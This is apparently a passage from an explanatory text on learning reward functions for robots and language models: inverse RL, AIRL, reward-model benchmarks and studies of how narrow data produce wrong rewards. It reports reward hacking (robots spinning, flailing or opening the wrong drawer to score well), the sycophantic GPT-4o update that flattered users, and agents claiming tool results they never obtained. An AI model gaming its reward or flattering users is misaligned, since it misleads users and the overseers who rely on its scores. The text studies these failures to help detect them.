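The method assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal and that the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses. It therefore treats habits as preferences. If the cyclist takes the quieter route only because nobody has mentioned the other one, the method will still infer a liking for quiet roads. Brown and colleagues similarly object that a reward fitted this way justifies the demonstrations even when they are bad, so an agent trained on it seldom does much better than the demonstrator.

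The formula also treats the demonstrator as choosing whole trajectories, including the parts decided by chance. Freire and colleagues point out that this causes errors when the environment is random. Suppose a short cut sometimes saves a cyclist ten minutes and sometimes ends in a river. The formula predicts that a good cyclist will often follow the trajectory that saves time, but nobody can choose that trajectory without risking the river. A later version, maximum *causal* entropy, avoids this mistake by modelling each action given the state.

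### The adversarial version

The sum Z is another obstacle, because a robot has far too many possible trajectories to add up. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) replaces it with samples from a policy that trains alongside the reward. In each round of the paper's algorithm, AIRL, the current policy produces some trajectories, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy then trains to look more like the expert.

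The form of the discriminator is what allows a reward to come out of it. For a step from state s to s′ by action a, the probability that the step is the expert's is

D = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a, and f is the function to be learned. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The policy therefore gains by earning a high f and by keeping its actions varied. When it has become indistinguishable from the expert, D is one half everywhere, so D itself holds no information about the reward, but f still does.

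Left unrestricted, f ends up as the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. Training on the advantage works in the original environment. It also tells the agent which action the expert would take there, even after a change that makes another action better. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

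The terms in h are potential shaping, which demonstrations cannot determine (section 1). The engineer discards h, which is meant to absorb the shaping, and keeps g. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward up to a constant, under a technical condition on how the states connect. In random worlds with 16 states, the method recovered the true reward. In larger tasks that changed after the reward was learned, agents trained on g still did well where earlier methods failed.

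AIRL still assumes that the expert is optimal apart from some deliberate variety, and restricting g to states adds the assumption that the reward doesn't depend on the action. A penalty for large torques does depend on the action, so g can't express it. Fu and colleagues prove that this restriction is necessary if the reward is to stay correct under every possible change in how the environment responds. Methods of this kind also failed on Atari games in tests that Brown and colleagues cite, even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning.

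### Scores and written judgements for language models

A *scalar* reward model for text is a language model whose final layer has been replaced so that it outputs one number for the whole answer instead of a probability for each possible next word. Engineers fit it to preference pairs with the loss from the worked example, except that the sum over steps now has a single term. The Skywork models from the last section work this way.

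The main argument for this form is speed. The model reads an answer once and returns a number, which helps when training produces a great many answers to score. The accuracy of the small Skywork models also supports it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects that a single number compresses many kinds of judgement and leaves the reasons implicit, so the model may rely on length or formatting without anyone noticing.

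A *generative* reward model reads a prompt with two answers, discusses them in writing and then names the better one. A simple program extracts the verdict. A general-purpose language model can do this without special training. To improve it, engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Lai and colleagues give the reward of 1 only if the written reasons also agree with a reference judgement written by another language model, Gemini 3 Pro.

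On RewardBench 2, a public set of test comparisons, training on verdicts alone raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 82.7 to 89.2 per cent, but that of a 14-billion-parameter model only from 87.9 to 88.1. When the training also included the reasons, the larger model reached 92.0 per cent. Longer reasoning made little difference to the accuracy of general-purpose models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.5 percentage points and GPT-5 lost 0.8. The comparison includes no scalar models, so it can't show which form predicts preferences better.

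The stronger argument for written judgements is that people can read and correct them. A scalar model that prefers bulleted lists gives them a higher score without a reason, while a generative model's written judgement may cite the bullets as its reason. However, Lai and colleagues found that the written reasons are often unsound even when the verdict is right. The reasons also need not describe what determined the verdict. Generative models are slower too, because they write a passage for every comparison. Their verdicts compare two answers rather than score one, so the engineer must decide what to compare each new answer with to get a reward for it.

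### Scoring an agent step by step

A language-model agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. An *outcome* reward model gives the whole run one score, which doesn't show which actions made it succeed or fail. A *process* reward model scores each step, so it can show where a run went wrong and which of several attempts is going well.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents seldom have a process reward model. In mathematics, a program can score a step by letting the model finish the problem many times from there and counting the successes. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and try again. Paying people to label every step of long runs is very expensive, and process reward models built for one kind of task often do badly on another.

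Their alternative needs no labels. Language models usually go through reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from a reference model, typically the same model before that training. The best policy under such a penalty makes an action more probable than the reference does when the action is better than average, and less probable when it is worse. The change in probability therefore reveals the advantage:

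A(s, a) = β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref the reference, and β the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, if training raised the probability of a tool call from 0.2 to 0.6, the call scores log 3, or about 1.1. If training lowered the probability from 0.6 to 0.2, the call scores about −1.1. The method computes this score for each token (a word or part of a word) and combines the token scores into a score for the step.

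Oh and colleagues tested the scores on five benchmarks with four model families. The scores helped choose the best of eight attempts, predict failure and find the step that caused it, and overall they did better than reward models trained for the purpose. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers chose the best way to combine the token scores for each task. The theory also assumes that the trained policy is optimal, but no real policy is.

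The score also depends on the reward the policy trained on. If that reward favoured confident wrong answers, a step towards one counts as progress. AIRL also produces an advantage when f is unrestricted, so Fu and colleagues' warning about changed environments applies here too. The tests used the scores only to rank or diagnose finished runs. An agent trained to maximise them would be far more likely to exploit their errors.

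### Reward models for robots

Outside a simulator, a robot often has no direct reading of where objects are, so its reward model has to work from camera images. One approach starts from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The engineer gives the model a description of the task and a video of a run, and uses the usual loss to fit its scores to comparisons between runs. The model's earlier training on images and text helps because a new network would have to learn what a door handle looks like from the preference labels alone.

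Prior knowledge can also enter as a formula. Cao and colleagues, whose starting rewards appeared in the last section, add a learned correction to a reward that they leave unchanged:

learned reward = starting reward + correction

The correction is the average of three small networks, which take the state, the action and the value of the starting reward as inputs. The researchers train these networks on preference pairs, applying the cross-entropy loss to the sum of the starting reward and the correction. One kind of starting reward was a program. GPT-5 wrote five candidates from a description of the task, and the researchers kept the one that ran best. This kind gave the highest success rates in the simulated arm tasks where the robot could read the positions of objects directly. When the robot had to work from images, a reward that AIRL had learned from 100 demonstrations did best, probably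 because the agent could also reuse the part of the network that had learned to interpret the images.

The more obvious approach is to keep training the starting reward network on preferences. On a button-pressing task with a starting reward learned by AIRL, this levelled off at 20 per cent success, while adding a correction to the starting reward reached 100 per cent. Cao and colleagues attribute the poorer result to the abrupt change of loss function, which can destroy what the network had already learned.

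They also rescale the starting reward to a comparable size and limit the correction to between −1 and 1. In the cycling example, a starting reward of minus the distance to the station would keep falling as a rider overshot. The correction could offset only a little of that drop, even if it had learned to reward travelling east. A bad starting reward would be just as hard to correct far from the data, although the robots still learned in tests that reversed the meaning of the starting reward.

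## How narrow data produce a wrong reward

Two rewards that agree on every recorded pair, like the two in the cycling example, can disagree sharply elsewhere. We can calculate how much harm this does in a one-dimensional version of the feeding robot from section 1.

### A spoon on a line

A spoon is at an integer position x, and the patient's mouth is at 0. The true reward is −|x|, which is highest at the mouth and falls by 1 with each step away in either direction. In every recording, the spoon is at the mouth or in front of it, so x is 0 or negative. In that range −|x| equals x, so a reward of x fits the data exactly as well as the true reward.

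The two rewards differ behind the head. For example, x = +2 is two steps behind the mouth and x = −1 is one step in front of it. Their true rewards are −2 and −1, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a judge a 0.269 probability of choosing x = +2. Under the reward "x", their rewards are 2 and −1, and that probability is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.953.

Suppose an agent starts at −3 and makes ten moves of at most one step each, collecting the reward of each position it moves to. The best policy for the true reward goes to the mouth and stays there, for a return of −3. The best policy for "x" continues to +7. Its return is 25 under the learned reward and −31 under the true reward, so the regret is 28. With twenty moves the regret is 153, because the learned reward increases with every step and the policy never stops.

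A few recordings from behind the head might not prevent this. If one pair in a hundred compares +2 with −1, and the judge always picks −1, the reward "x" gets that pair wrong but still has a held-out accuracy of 99 per cent. Its loss on that pair is 3.05, compared with 0.31 for the true reward, but averaged over all hundred pairs the difference is only 0.027. If the network represents a straight line more easily than a bend, training may stop before it corrects such a small error.

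### Three robots with accurate reward models

Tien and colleagues looked for the same failure in larger tasks, using data that nobody had designed to mislead. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target, and the true reward penalises distance from the target and large torques. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. The true reward depends on the distance to the mouth, the amount of food eaten and spilled, and penalties for actions that cause discomfort, such as pressing too hard. In Itch Scratching, the robot rubs a tool over a spot on the patient's arm.

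The conditions favored the reward model, which had 52,326 pairs with error-free labels and inputs that included everything the true reward depends on. For each task, the researchers trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three *seeds* (repeats with different random numbers). The last two rows of the table list the policy trained on the learned reward first.

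| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy of the reward model | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success rate after training on the learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate after training on the true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Learned return of the two policies | 45.0 and 3.4 | 277.2 and 124.0 | 16.6 and 10.3 |
| True return of the two policies | −42.7 and −5.6 | −27.4 and 128.9 | −47.2 and 248.4 |

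In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward has the higher learned return but the lower true return, as in the example of the spoon on the line.

The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. The reward model had correctly scored a folded arm below one that touched the target, but it gave a much higher score to a folded arm that was also spinning. The Feeding model correctly ranked spilling food below feeding the patient, but it gave an even higher score to moving the spoon towards the back of the head. In Itch Scratching, the model ranked flailing below scratching, but the trained robot flailed in another way, turning the last section of its arm in circles while trying to keep the tool near the itch.

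The same thing happened in a fourth task, landing a simulated spacecraft. The reward model had a held-out accuracy of 0.943, but the policy trained on it had a true return of −747, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward.

### Spurious features

Eight of the 13 inputs to the Reacher model, including the joint angles and speeds, do not affect the true reward. In the training data, high-reward states had slightly higher joint speeds, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed.

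A slight error of this kind is very hard to detect in a test. Suppose the learned reward rises by 0.01 for each unit of speed, and by 0.3 as the fingertip moves from its starting point to the target. If speeds in the data never exceed 5, speed contributes at most 0.05 and seldom changes which of two runs scores higher. But an arm spinning at a speed of 100 gains 1 from speed alone, more than three times the 0.3 it could gain by reaching the target.

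Removing all eight spurious inputs greatly improved the Reacher policy. When the researchers removed only some of them, performance fell almost in proportion to the number that remained. Removing all eight also slightly raised accuracy on held-out pairs, so the data contained some evidence against these inputs. Across the experiments, however, held-out accuracy predicted policy performance poorly, and a more accurate reward model sometimes produced a worse policy.

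### A relevant feature used wrongly

The same treatment did not help in Feeding, where the main error was using the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. That error involves an input that the true reward does depend on.

The data were less one-sided than in the toy case. They included some positions beyond the mouth, but far more of the bad states lay in front of it, so moving forward usually improved the state. The Itch Scratching data had a similar imbalance, and the reward model trained on them made the same mistake.

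Deleting the input would not fix this, because the reward model needs the mouth's position. An engineer could supply the absolute distance instead, but would then be hand-coding part of the reward that the model was supposed to learn.

### Mistakes in the labels

Tien and colleagues repeated the experiments with simulated teachers like those in section 2. Held-out accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse, even with the random teacher, which gave only a small share of wrong labels. With that teacher and the one that skips pairs of bad runs, held-out accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

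More data did not compensate. With the random teacher, a larger dataset appeared to make the policy worse, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed. Some reward models that ordered 99.5 per cent of validation pairs correctly led to worse policies than models trained on less data that ordered 98.5 per cent correctly. Noise and spurious features together also did a lot of harm.

### What the reward model cannot see

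In another version of Feeding, the reward model had no information about the food. A policy trained on its scores succeeded in 4 per cent of runs, compared with 97.3 per cent when the reward model had full information. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

A policy trained on the true reward reached 99 per cent with the same restricted view. It could learn which movements to avoid without seeing the food, because the true reward fell whenever food was spilled. The reward model has a harder task because it must infer from the positions of the arm and spoon whether anyone has eaten. It put too much weight on the distance to the mouth, and also learned to depend on a joint angle and two components of the action, none of which is relevant to the true reward.

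The 97.3 per cent is much higher than the 60.3 per cent in the table above, probably because this comparison used a larger network. The failure in Feeding is therefore not inevitable with these data. But both reward models would have had high held-out accuracy, so that measure alone would not have shown which one to use.

### Features that matter only in combination

Scratching counts only when the tool touches the target, the contact is far enough from the previous one, and the force stays below a limit. The reward model received all the numbers needed to check these conditions, including those from the previous step, but it never learned the rule. More data, a larger network, perfect labels and removing spurious inputs all failed to produce a policy that scratched.

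Performance improved drastically when the researchers added one input, "scratched", which indicates whether the robot has just made a proper scratching movement. They suspect that without it, the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a run and involve only a few variables. The true rule involves many variables, each of which matters only in certain circumstances. As with the absolute distance in Feeding, a person has to know which feature is missing to fix the problem this way.

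### Larger networks and more data

A larger network can represent more complicated rewards, including the right one, but it also has more ways to fit the training data with a wrong one. Tien and colleagues compared their usual network with others that had three or four layers of 256 units. Performance improved steadily with size only on Feeding with the largest dataset. On Reacher, performance improved at first, then fell below that of the smallest network. With small datasets, larger networks made performance worse.

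More data also had uneven effects. In Reacher, held-out accuracy rose from 0.939 with the smallest dataset to 0.966 with the largest, and the success rate rose slightly, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. More data did correct the learned reward in HalfCheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain when more data should help. They treat preference data for language models as an experiment in which the texts are treatments and the labels are outcomes. Learning the effect of one feature requires cases in which it varies independently of the others. If such cases are rare, separating the features takes a great deal of data. For example, work-related prompts tend to get formal answers. If only one pair in 1,000 departs from this link between topic and tone,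 a dataset of 52,326 pairs contains about 52 that help to separate the two.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when two features always occur together. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in the training data for the picking task, that cube was always red. A standard reward model ordered 98 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but only 54 per cent once the researchers swapped the colours. When the model used camera images, its accuracy fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model must usually have ranked pairs by colour.

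Raising the number of pairs per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the standard method. However, the drop in performance varied between tasks. When the arm had to push the larger cube, colour and size were just as closely linked, but a model that used the objects' positions and properties instead of images fell only from 100 to 98.7 per cent. Since the data did not show whether size or colour mattered, the network must have learned whichever was easier to learn, which was sometimes the right feature.

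The same problem can arise without a separate reward model. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes an analysis by Moya and colleagues of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs. They trace the model's reliance on spurious features to the data's average bias towards those features and to the correlation between those features and the ones that matter. More pairs from the same source would not change either property.

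### How optimisation enlarges a small error

In a held-out test, a reward model's error counts only as often as it comes up in the test pairs. But training pushes an agent toward whatever scores highest, so if an unfamiliar state has an inflated score, the agent will tend to visit it more and more often. As it does, its behaviour looks less like the data on which the reward model looked accurate.

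Tien and colleagues measured this shift by training a classifier to distinguish the reward model's training data from the finished policy's runs. They used its output to estimate the *KL divergence*, a measure of the difference between two distributions, in both directions and added the two estimates. The sum is 0 when the distributions are identical. For Feeding, it was 4.7 when the reward model's input included the food and 45.7 when it did not. For Itch Scratching, it was 8.6 with the "scratched" input and 15.6 without it. In both comparisons, the worse policy had moved further from the data, although this doesn't prove that the distance made it worse.

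Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive a limit on the damage from selecting by a flawed score. They study robots that plan with a reward model instead of training on it. At each moment the robot generates 256 candidate plans by adding noise to the plan of a policy that imitates demonstrations. It scores every candidate with the reward model, averages the plans with more weight on those that score well, and carries out the first action. A harder search concentrates the weight on fewer plans. Compared with weighting all the candidates equally, the selection produces a gain in learned return and a gain or loss in true return, and these differ by a limited amount:

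|learned gain − true gain| ≤ σ × s

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the candidate plans. An error shared by every plan doesn't count, because it doesn't change which one looks best. The other factor, s, measures how selective the search is. If plan i has wᵢ times the weight it would have under equal weighting, s is the square root of the average of (wᵢ − 1)². Keeping the best half of the plans gives s = 1, and keeping only the best of 256 gives about 16. With the same reward model, the second can therefore be about 16 times as misleading as the first.

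This is the worst case, in which the reward model overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight that plan receives. It also grows faster than the apparent benefit. Going from 256 candidates to 1,024 doubles the worst case, but if the scores follow a bell curve, the best score's lead over the average grows by little more than a tenth.

In one experiment, a simulated arm had to open a drawer, and one of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true returns. When the labeller chose a clip, the choice matched the true ranking 97.6 per cent of the time. The reward model trained on these human labels had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, 0.97. The imitating policy opened the drawer in all ten runs. The planner opened it in all 20 runs with the gentlest search but in none with a hard search, because the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. A hard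 search with the true reward succeeded every time, so the reward model caused the failures.

The labeller could not decide 55 of the 300 pairs. When a program ordered all 300 by true return, the hard search opened the drawer in 6 runs out of 10. Dropping 55 random pairs gave the same result, but dropping the 55 undecided ones brought successes back to zero. Success apparently depended on the order of the pairs that were hardest to judge. The random teacher's few mistakes in the earlier study also fell mainly on close pairs, which may be why they did so much damage.

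Held-out accuracy did not predict how well a reward model would rank the planner's own candidates. A reward model for a drawer task, fitted to 500 synthetic labels, had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores for the candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the correlation was 0.08 from step to step in the labelled data but 0.66 across the candidates.

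Searching outside the labelled data did not always lower the true return. In the window-opening task, a hard search improved the true return with every number of labels tested, although most of the states involved were outside the labelled data. More labels helped in some tasks but not in others. Increasing the number from 500 to 2,000 made a hard search safe in the drawer task, but not in a task where the arm slides a plate.

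### Human judges and physical robots

The study by Tien and colleagues used only simulated tasks, and a program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. It also used only three seeds, so Feeding's average success rate of 0.603 could come from three mediocre policies, or from two good ones and a complete failure. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, ran a standard method with five seeds in small grid worlds with planted spurious features. They found that methods differed mainly in how many seeds ended up with the spurious goal. Such variation between seeds makes the exact success rates uncertain, but it can hardly explain a gap as large as 0.013 against 0.970.

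The drawer experiment used human judges instead of the program, but there were only two, and its robot was still simulated. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human judgements of real robots on video. They argue that such models are trained on too few failures, because failures are costly to record and researchers often filter them out. One of the three, for example, learned from expert demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them. The models ordered 72 to 77 per cent of pairs as people did when the task was picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent when it was using tools.

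In one video, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it had been told to avoid. All three models gave high scores, which kept rising through the collision. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models reward signs of progress, which accompany success in their training data. A common test for these models checks whether the score rises in step with time in videos of experts, so a model that rewards any visible progress would pass. The researchers did not train a robot on these scores, so the study shows errors in the rewards but not how an agent would exploit them.

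*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a chest but sometimes opened the upper one. Before this training, it succeeded in 17.2 per cent of simulated runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training instead on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-drawer failures.

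Robometer had looked reliable beforehand because, given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy's runs, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But most failures are runs in which the robot achieves little, which are easy to recognise. When the failure is a wrong drawer, Robometer scores the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

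A standard result about reinforcement learning explains why both outcomes became more common. With a penalty for straying from the initial policy, the best policy gives each run a probability proportional to its initial probability times exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose exp(score/β) is twice as large for successes and wrong-drawer runs as for all other runs. Starting from the robot's initial rates, success then rises from 17.2 to 26.2 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14.1 to 21.5 per cent, while the lower-scoring runs become less common. An outcome can therefore become more common without scoring higher than success, as long as it scores higher than the runs it replaces.

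The effect carried over when the researchers moved policies trained in simulation to a real robot arm and ran 120 trials for each reward. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials. This rose to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training on task completion. Success also rose under both rewards, so an engineer who watched only the success rate would have missed the problem.

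## Testing reward models for language on held-out comparisons

The feeding robot's reward model passed its held-out test, and only the simulator's true reward revealed its error. Engineers who train language models usually have no true reward, so they rely more on held-out comparisons and look for ones that a flawed reward model will get wrong. A fixed public set of such comparisons is a *benchmark*. Its designers need some idea of what a reward model might be scoring instead of quality.

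### Cues that stand in for quality

Length is the most familiar cue, and it can raise or lower scores. In the preference data described in section 2, longer answers scored slightly higher even with clean labels. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, found the reverse in mathematics. They fitted reward models to pairs of worked solutions and grouped the preferred solutions in the test set by length. A standard reward model's average score was markedly lower for longer solutions. This may overstate the effect of length itself. Harder problems need longer solutions, and the training labels only compare answers to the same prompt, so they don't determine how scores for different prompts compare.

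Reward models can also favour formatting over content. Lai and colleagues illustrate this with a user who froze during a presentation. One answer sympathises and gives some advice in a bulleted list, while the other explains the role of the amygdala in public speaking anxiety. A generative reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is the bulleted list. The mistake does no harm on this pair, but a policy trained on such judgments could earn the same reward by adding bullets to an unsympathetic answer.

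To measure the effect of agreeable phrasing, Yang and colleagues took a public set of human preferences between chatbot answers and added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. A program that looked only for this phrase, and guessed when both answers or neither had it, would pick the preferred answer in 80 per cent of the altered training pairs. A standard reward model trained on the original data did so in only 70.6 per cent of held-out pairs, so the phrase predicted the labels better than what the model had learned about quality.

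In the test set, the phrase appeared in 30 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers, and accuracy fell to 59.2 per cent. If the researchers added the phrase to each answer independently, 42 per cent of test pairs had it in only one answer. A model that always chose the answer with the phrase in those pairs, and was as accurate as before on the rest, would score about 62 per cent. The reward model scored slightly lower, so it probably chose the answer with the phrase nearly every time. The experiment shows how readily a reward model learns to favour a stock opening. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy in the usual sense of endorsing a user's mistaken opinion, because the phrase doesn't express agreement with any opinion.

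Rewording an answer without changing its meaning should barely change its score. This makes rewording a convenient test, because nobody has to judge the new version. Suppose a good answer scores 1.2 and a bad one 0.9. If a typo lowers the good answer's score by 0.5, the bad answer ranks higher even though the quality of the answers hasn't changed. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites *ReWordBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle. *ReWordBench* applies typos and paraphrases to the items of an older benchmark.

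Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model for text tends to favour answers by the language model it was built from, or by that model's close relatives, which is a cue no reader would notice. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and had many reward models rank them. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, ranked Qwen's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same held for the other families. The effect was slight, but it persisted when they separated the reward models by training data.

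### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

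OpenAI therefore attributes much, but not all, of the problem to the reward. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have done harm in combination, but it did not report their separate effects. The account also does not show that a reward model failed to predict its labels. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model that predicts the clicks perfectly will reward flattery and still score well on held-out clicks.

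Offline evaluations before release also looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. A set of comparisons can reveal that a reward model relies on a cue only if it includes pairs in which the cue favours the worse answer.

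### How a benchmark works

Each item in a typical benchmark consists of a prompt, a good answer and one or more worse answers. The reward model scores every answer, and the item counts as correct if the good answer gets the highest score. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of which are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one good answer and three worse ones, so random guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy.

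| Domain | What is wrong with the worse answers | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False statements, some of them made on instruction | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program tested the rule, and a person checked the quality |
| Maths | Wrong results | A majority vote among models' answers, then a person |
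| Safety | They comply with a request they should refuse | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then a person |
| Focus | They answer a slightly different question | People checked the method, but not every item |
| Ties | Wrong answers beside several right ones | A person |

The Ties domain is unusual because its prompts have several right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow," for example, has seven, and a good reward model should score all of them above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. Otherwise, a policy may gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by correcting a mistake.

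Other design choices stop a reward model from succeeding for the wrong reason. For the instruction-following items, the same language model wrote all four answers, so a general difference in quality could not reveal which one obeyed the rule. For the factuality items, some of the wrong answers came from models trying to answer correctly, and others from models told to insert subtle errors. Reward models detected the unintentional errors less reliably, so a benchmark made entirely of deliberate errors would overstate how well they detect mistakes.

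Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because the good answer has to outscore three others instead of one. If a reward model orders 90 per cent of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it puts the good answer first in only 73 per cent of items (0.9³). The RewardBench 2 figures of up to 92.0 per cent quoted in section 3 are higher because Lai and colleagues split each item into three separate pairs and left out Ties.

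The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from section 2 came first in Malik and colleagues' published ranking with 84.1, ahead of much larger general-purpose language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. But the Skywork model scored only 66.3 on precise instructions, and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9. A reward model with a high average score can therefore still have a domain in which it would often train a policy in the wrong direction.

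### Wrong trajectories for agents with tools

A language-model agent can write a polished final message that contradicts what its tools returned. A benchmark that shows the reward model only this message cannot test whether it notices the contradiction. Plan-RewardBench, the set of agent trajectories that Wang and colleagues built using the methods in section 2, also shows the reward model the available tools, the user's requests, and each tool call and result. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same task and tools, so they differ only in what the agent does.

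The 1,171 pairs cover four kinds of difficulty, each with its own typical mistakes. In planning tasks, the worse agent may stick to a plan after the user has changed the request. In error recovery, it may repeat a failed call unchanged. When the tools are irrelevant or missing, it may call them anyway or claim a result it never obtained. In safety tasks, it may refuse only after doing part of the harm.

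Wang and colleagues tried to keep length and format from revealing which trajectory was better. They matched length well in most of the set. In the hard multi-turn planning tasks, for example, the better trajectories average 6,523 tokens and the worse ones 6,554. The matching failed in the safety tasks, where the averages are 1,219 and 2,233, so always preferring the shorter trajectory may score well there. There are also only 51 safety pairs, so each is worth about two percentage points of accuracy.

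The general-purpose model Qwen-Plus had the highest average accuracy, 69.96 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. A scalar reward model with 70 billion parameters came close at 69.21. No evaluator was best at everything. GPT-5 led on safety with 84.8 per cent but scored only 45.8 on the hard multi-turn planning tasks, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy also fell as trajectories got longer. It was fairly steady below 4,000 tokens, but above 32,000 several evaluators did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for the language models that compared two trajectories, probably because they had to read both at once.

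The errors suggest that evaluators rely on cues that ordinary chat data would not reveal. When no tool was needed, evaluators often scored a trajectory with pointless tool calls above a direct answer. After a failed call, they tended to reward any retry, even an exact repeat. In their scores, a run of helpful turns also outweighed a safety violation at the end. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent could exploit the preference for pointless calls by padding its trajectories with irrelevant ones. That is plausible, but they did not train an agent to test this.

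### Answers that suit one user

By design, RewardBench 2 leaves out questions on which reasonable people differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on such questions. It uses real users' questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points the user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one following the list (the preferred answer) and one avoiding it (the rejected answer). Human raters gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for fit to the user and the rejected ones about 1.5.

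No reward model exceeded 75.94 per cent in any of the three subject areas. Even so, the models did surprisingly well given that, in the main test, they saw neither the list nor the user's history. Most readers would probably like some of the points on the lists. The pairs also differ somewhat in general quality, as raters gave the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.55 for helpfulness and the preferred ones 4.89 to 4.97. A high score may therefore partly reflect general quality.

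Most reward models became less accurate when given the user's past questions, apparently because they had not been trained on such input. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely preferences, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level.

A reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of comparisons. The Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 scores 84.1 per cent there, which is equivalent to ordering very roughly 94 per cent of pairs correctly if its errors are independent. The same model orders 65.9 per cent of pairs correctly on Plan-RewardBench and between 66.6 and 71.9 per cent on Personalized RewardBench.

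### Does the score predict training results?

A reward model has two main uses, and benchmark scores predict performance much better in one than in the other. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one, leaving the language model unchanged. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87.

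This is a strong result, but the researchers chose a fairly weak language model to write the answers. Stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that it hardly mattered which one the reward model picked, and reward models that did well on one task no longer tended to do well on the others.

The other use is reinforcement learning, which they did with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to imitate good answers but not yet trained on preferences. It averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The table groups the 17 reward models they tried. The best-of-16 results come from a slightly different set of tasks, so they are comparable only with each other.

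| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
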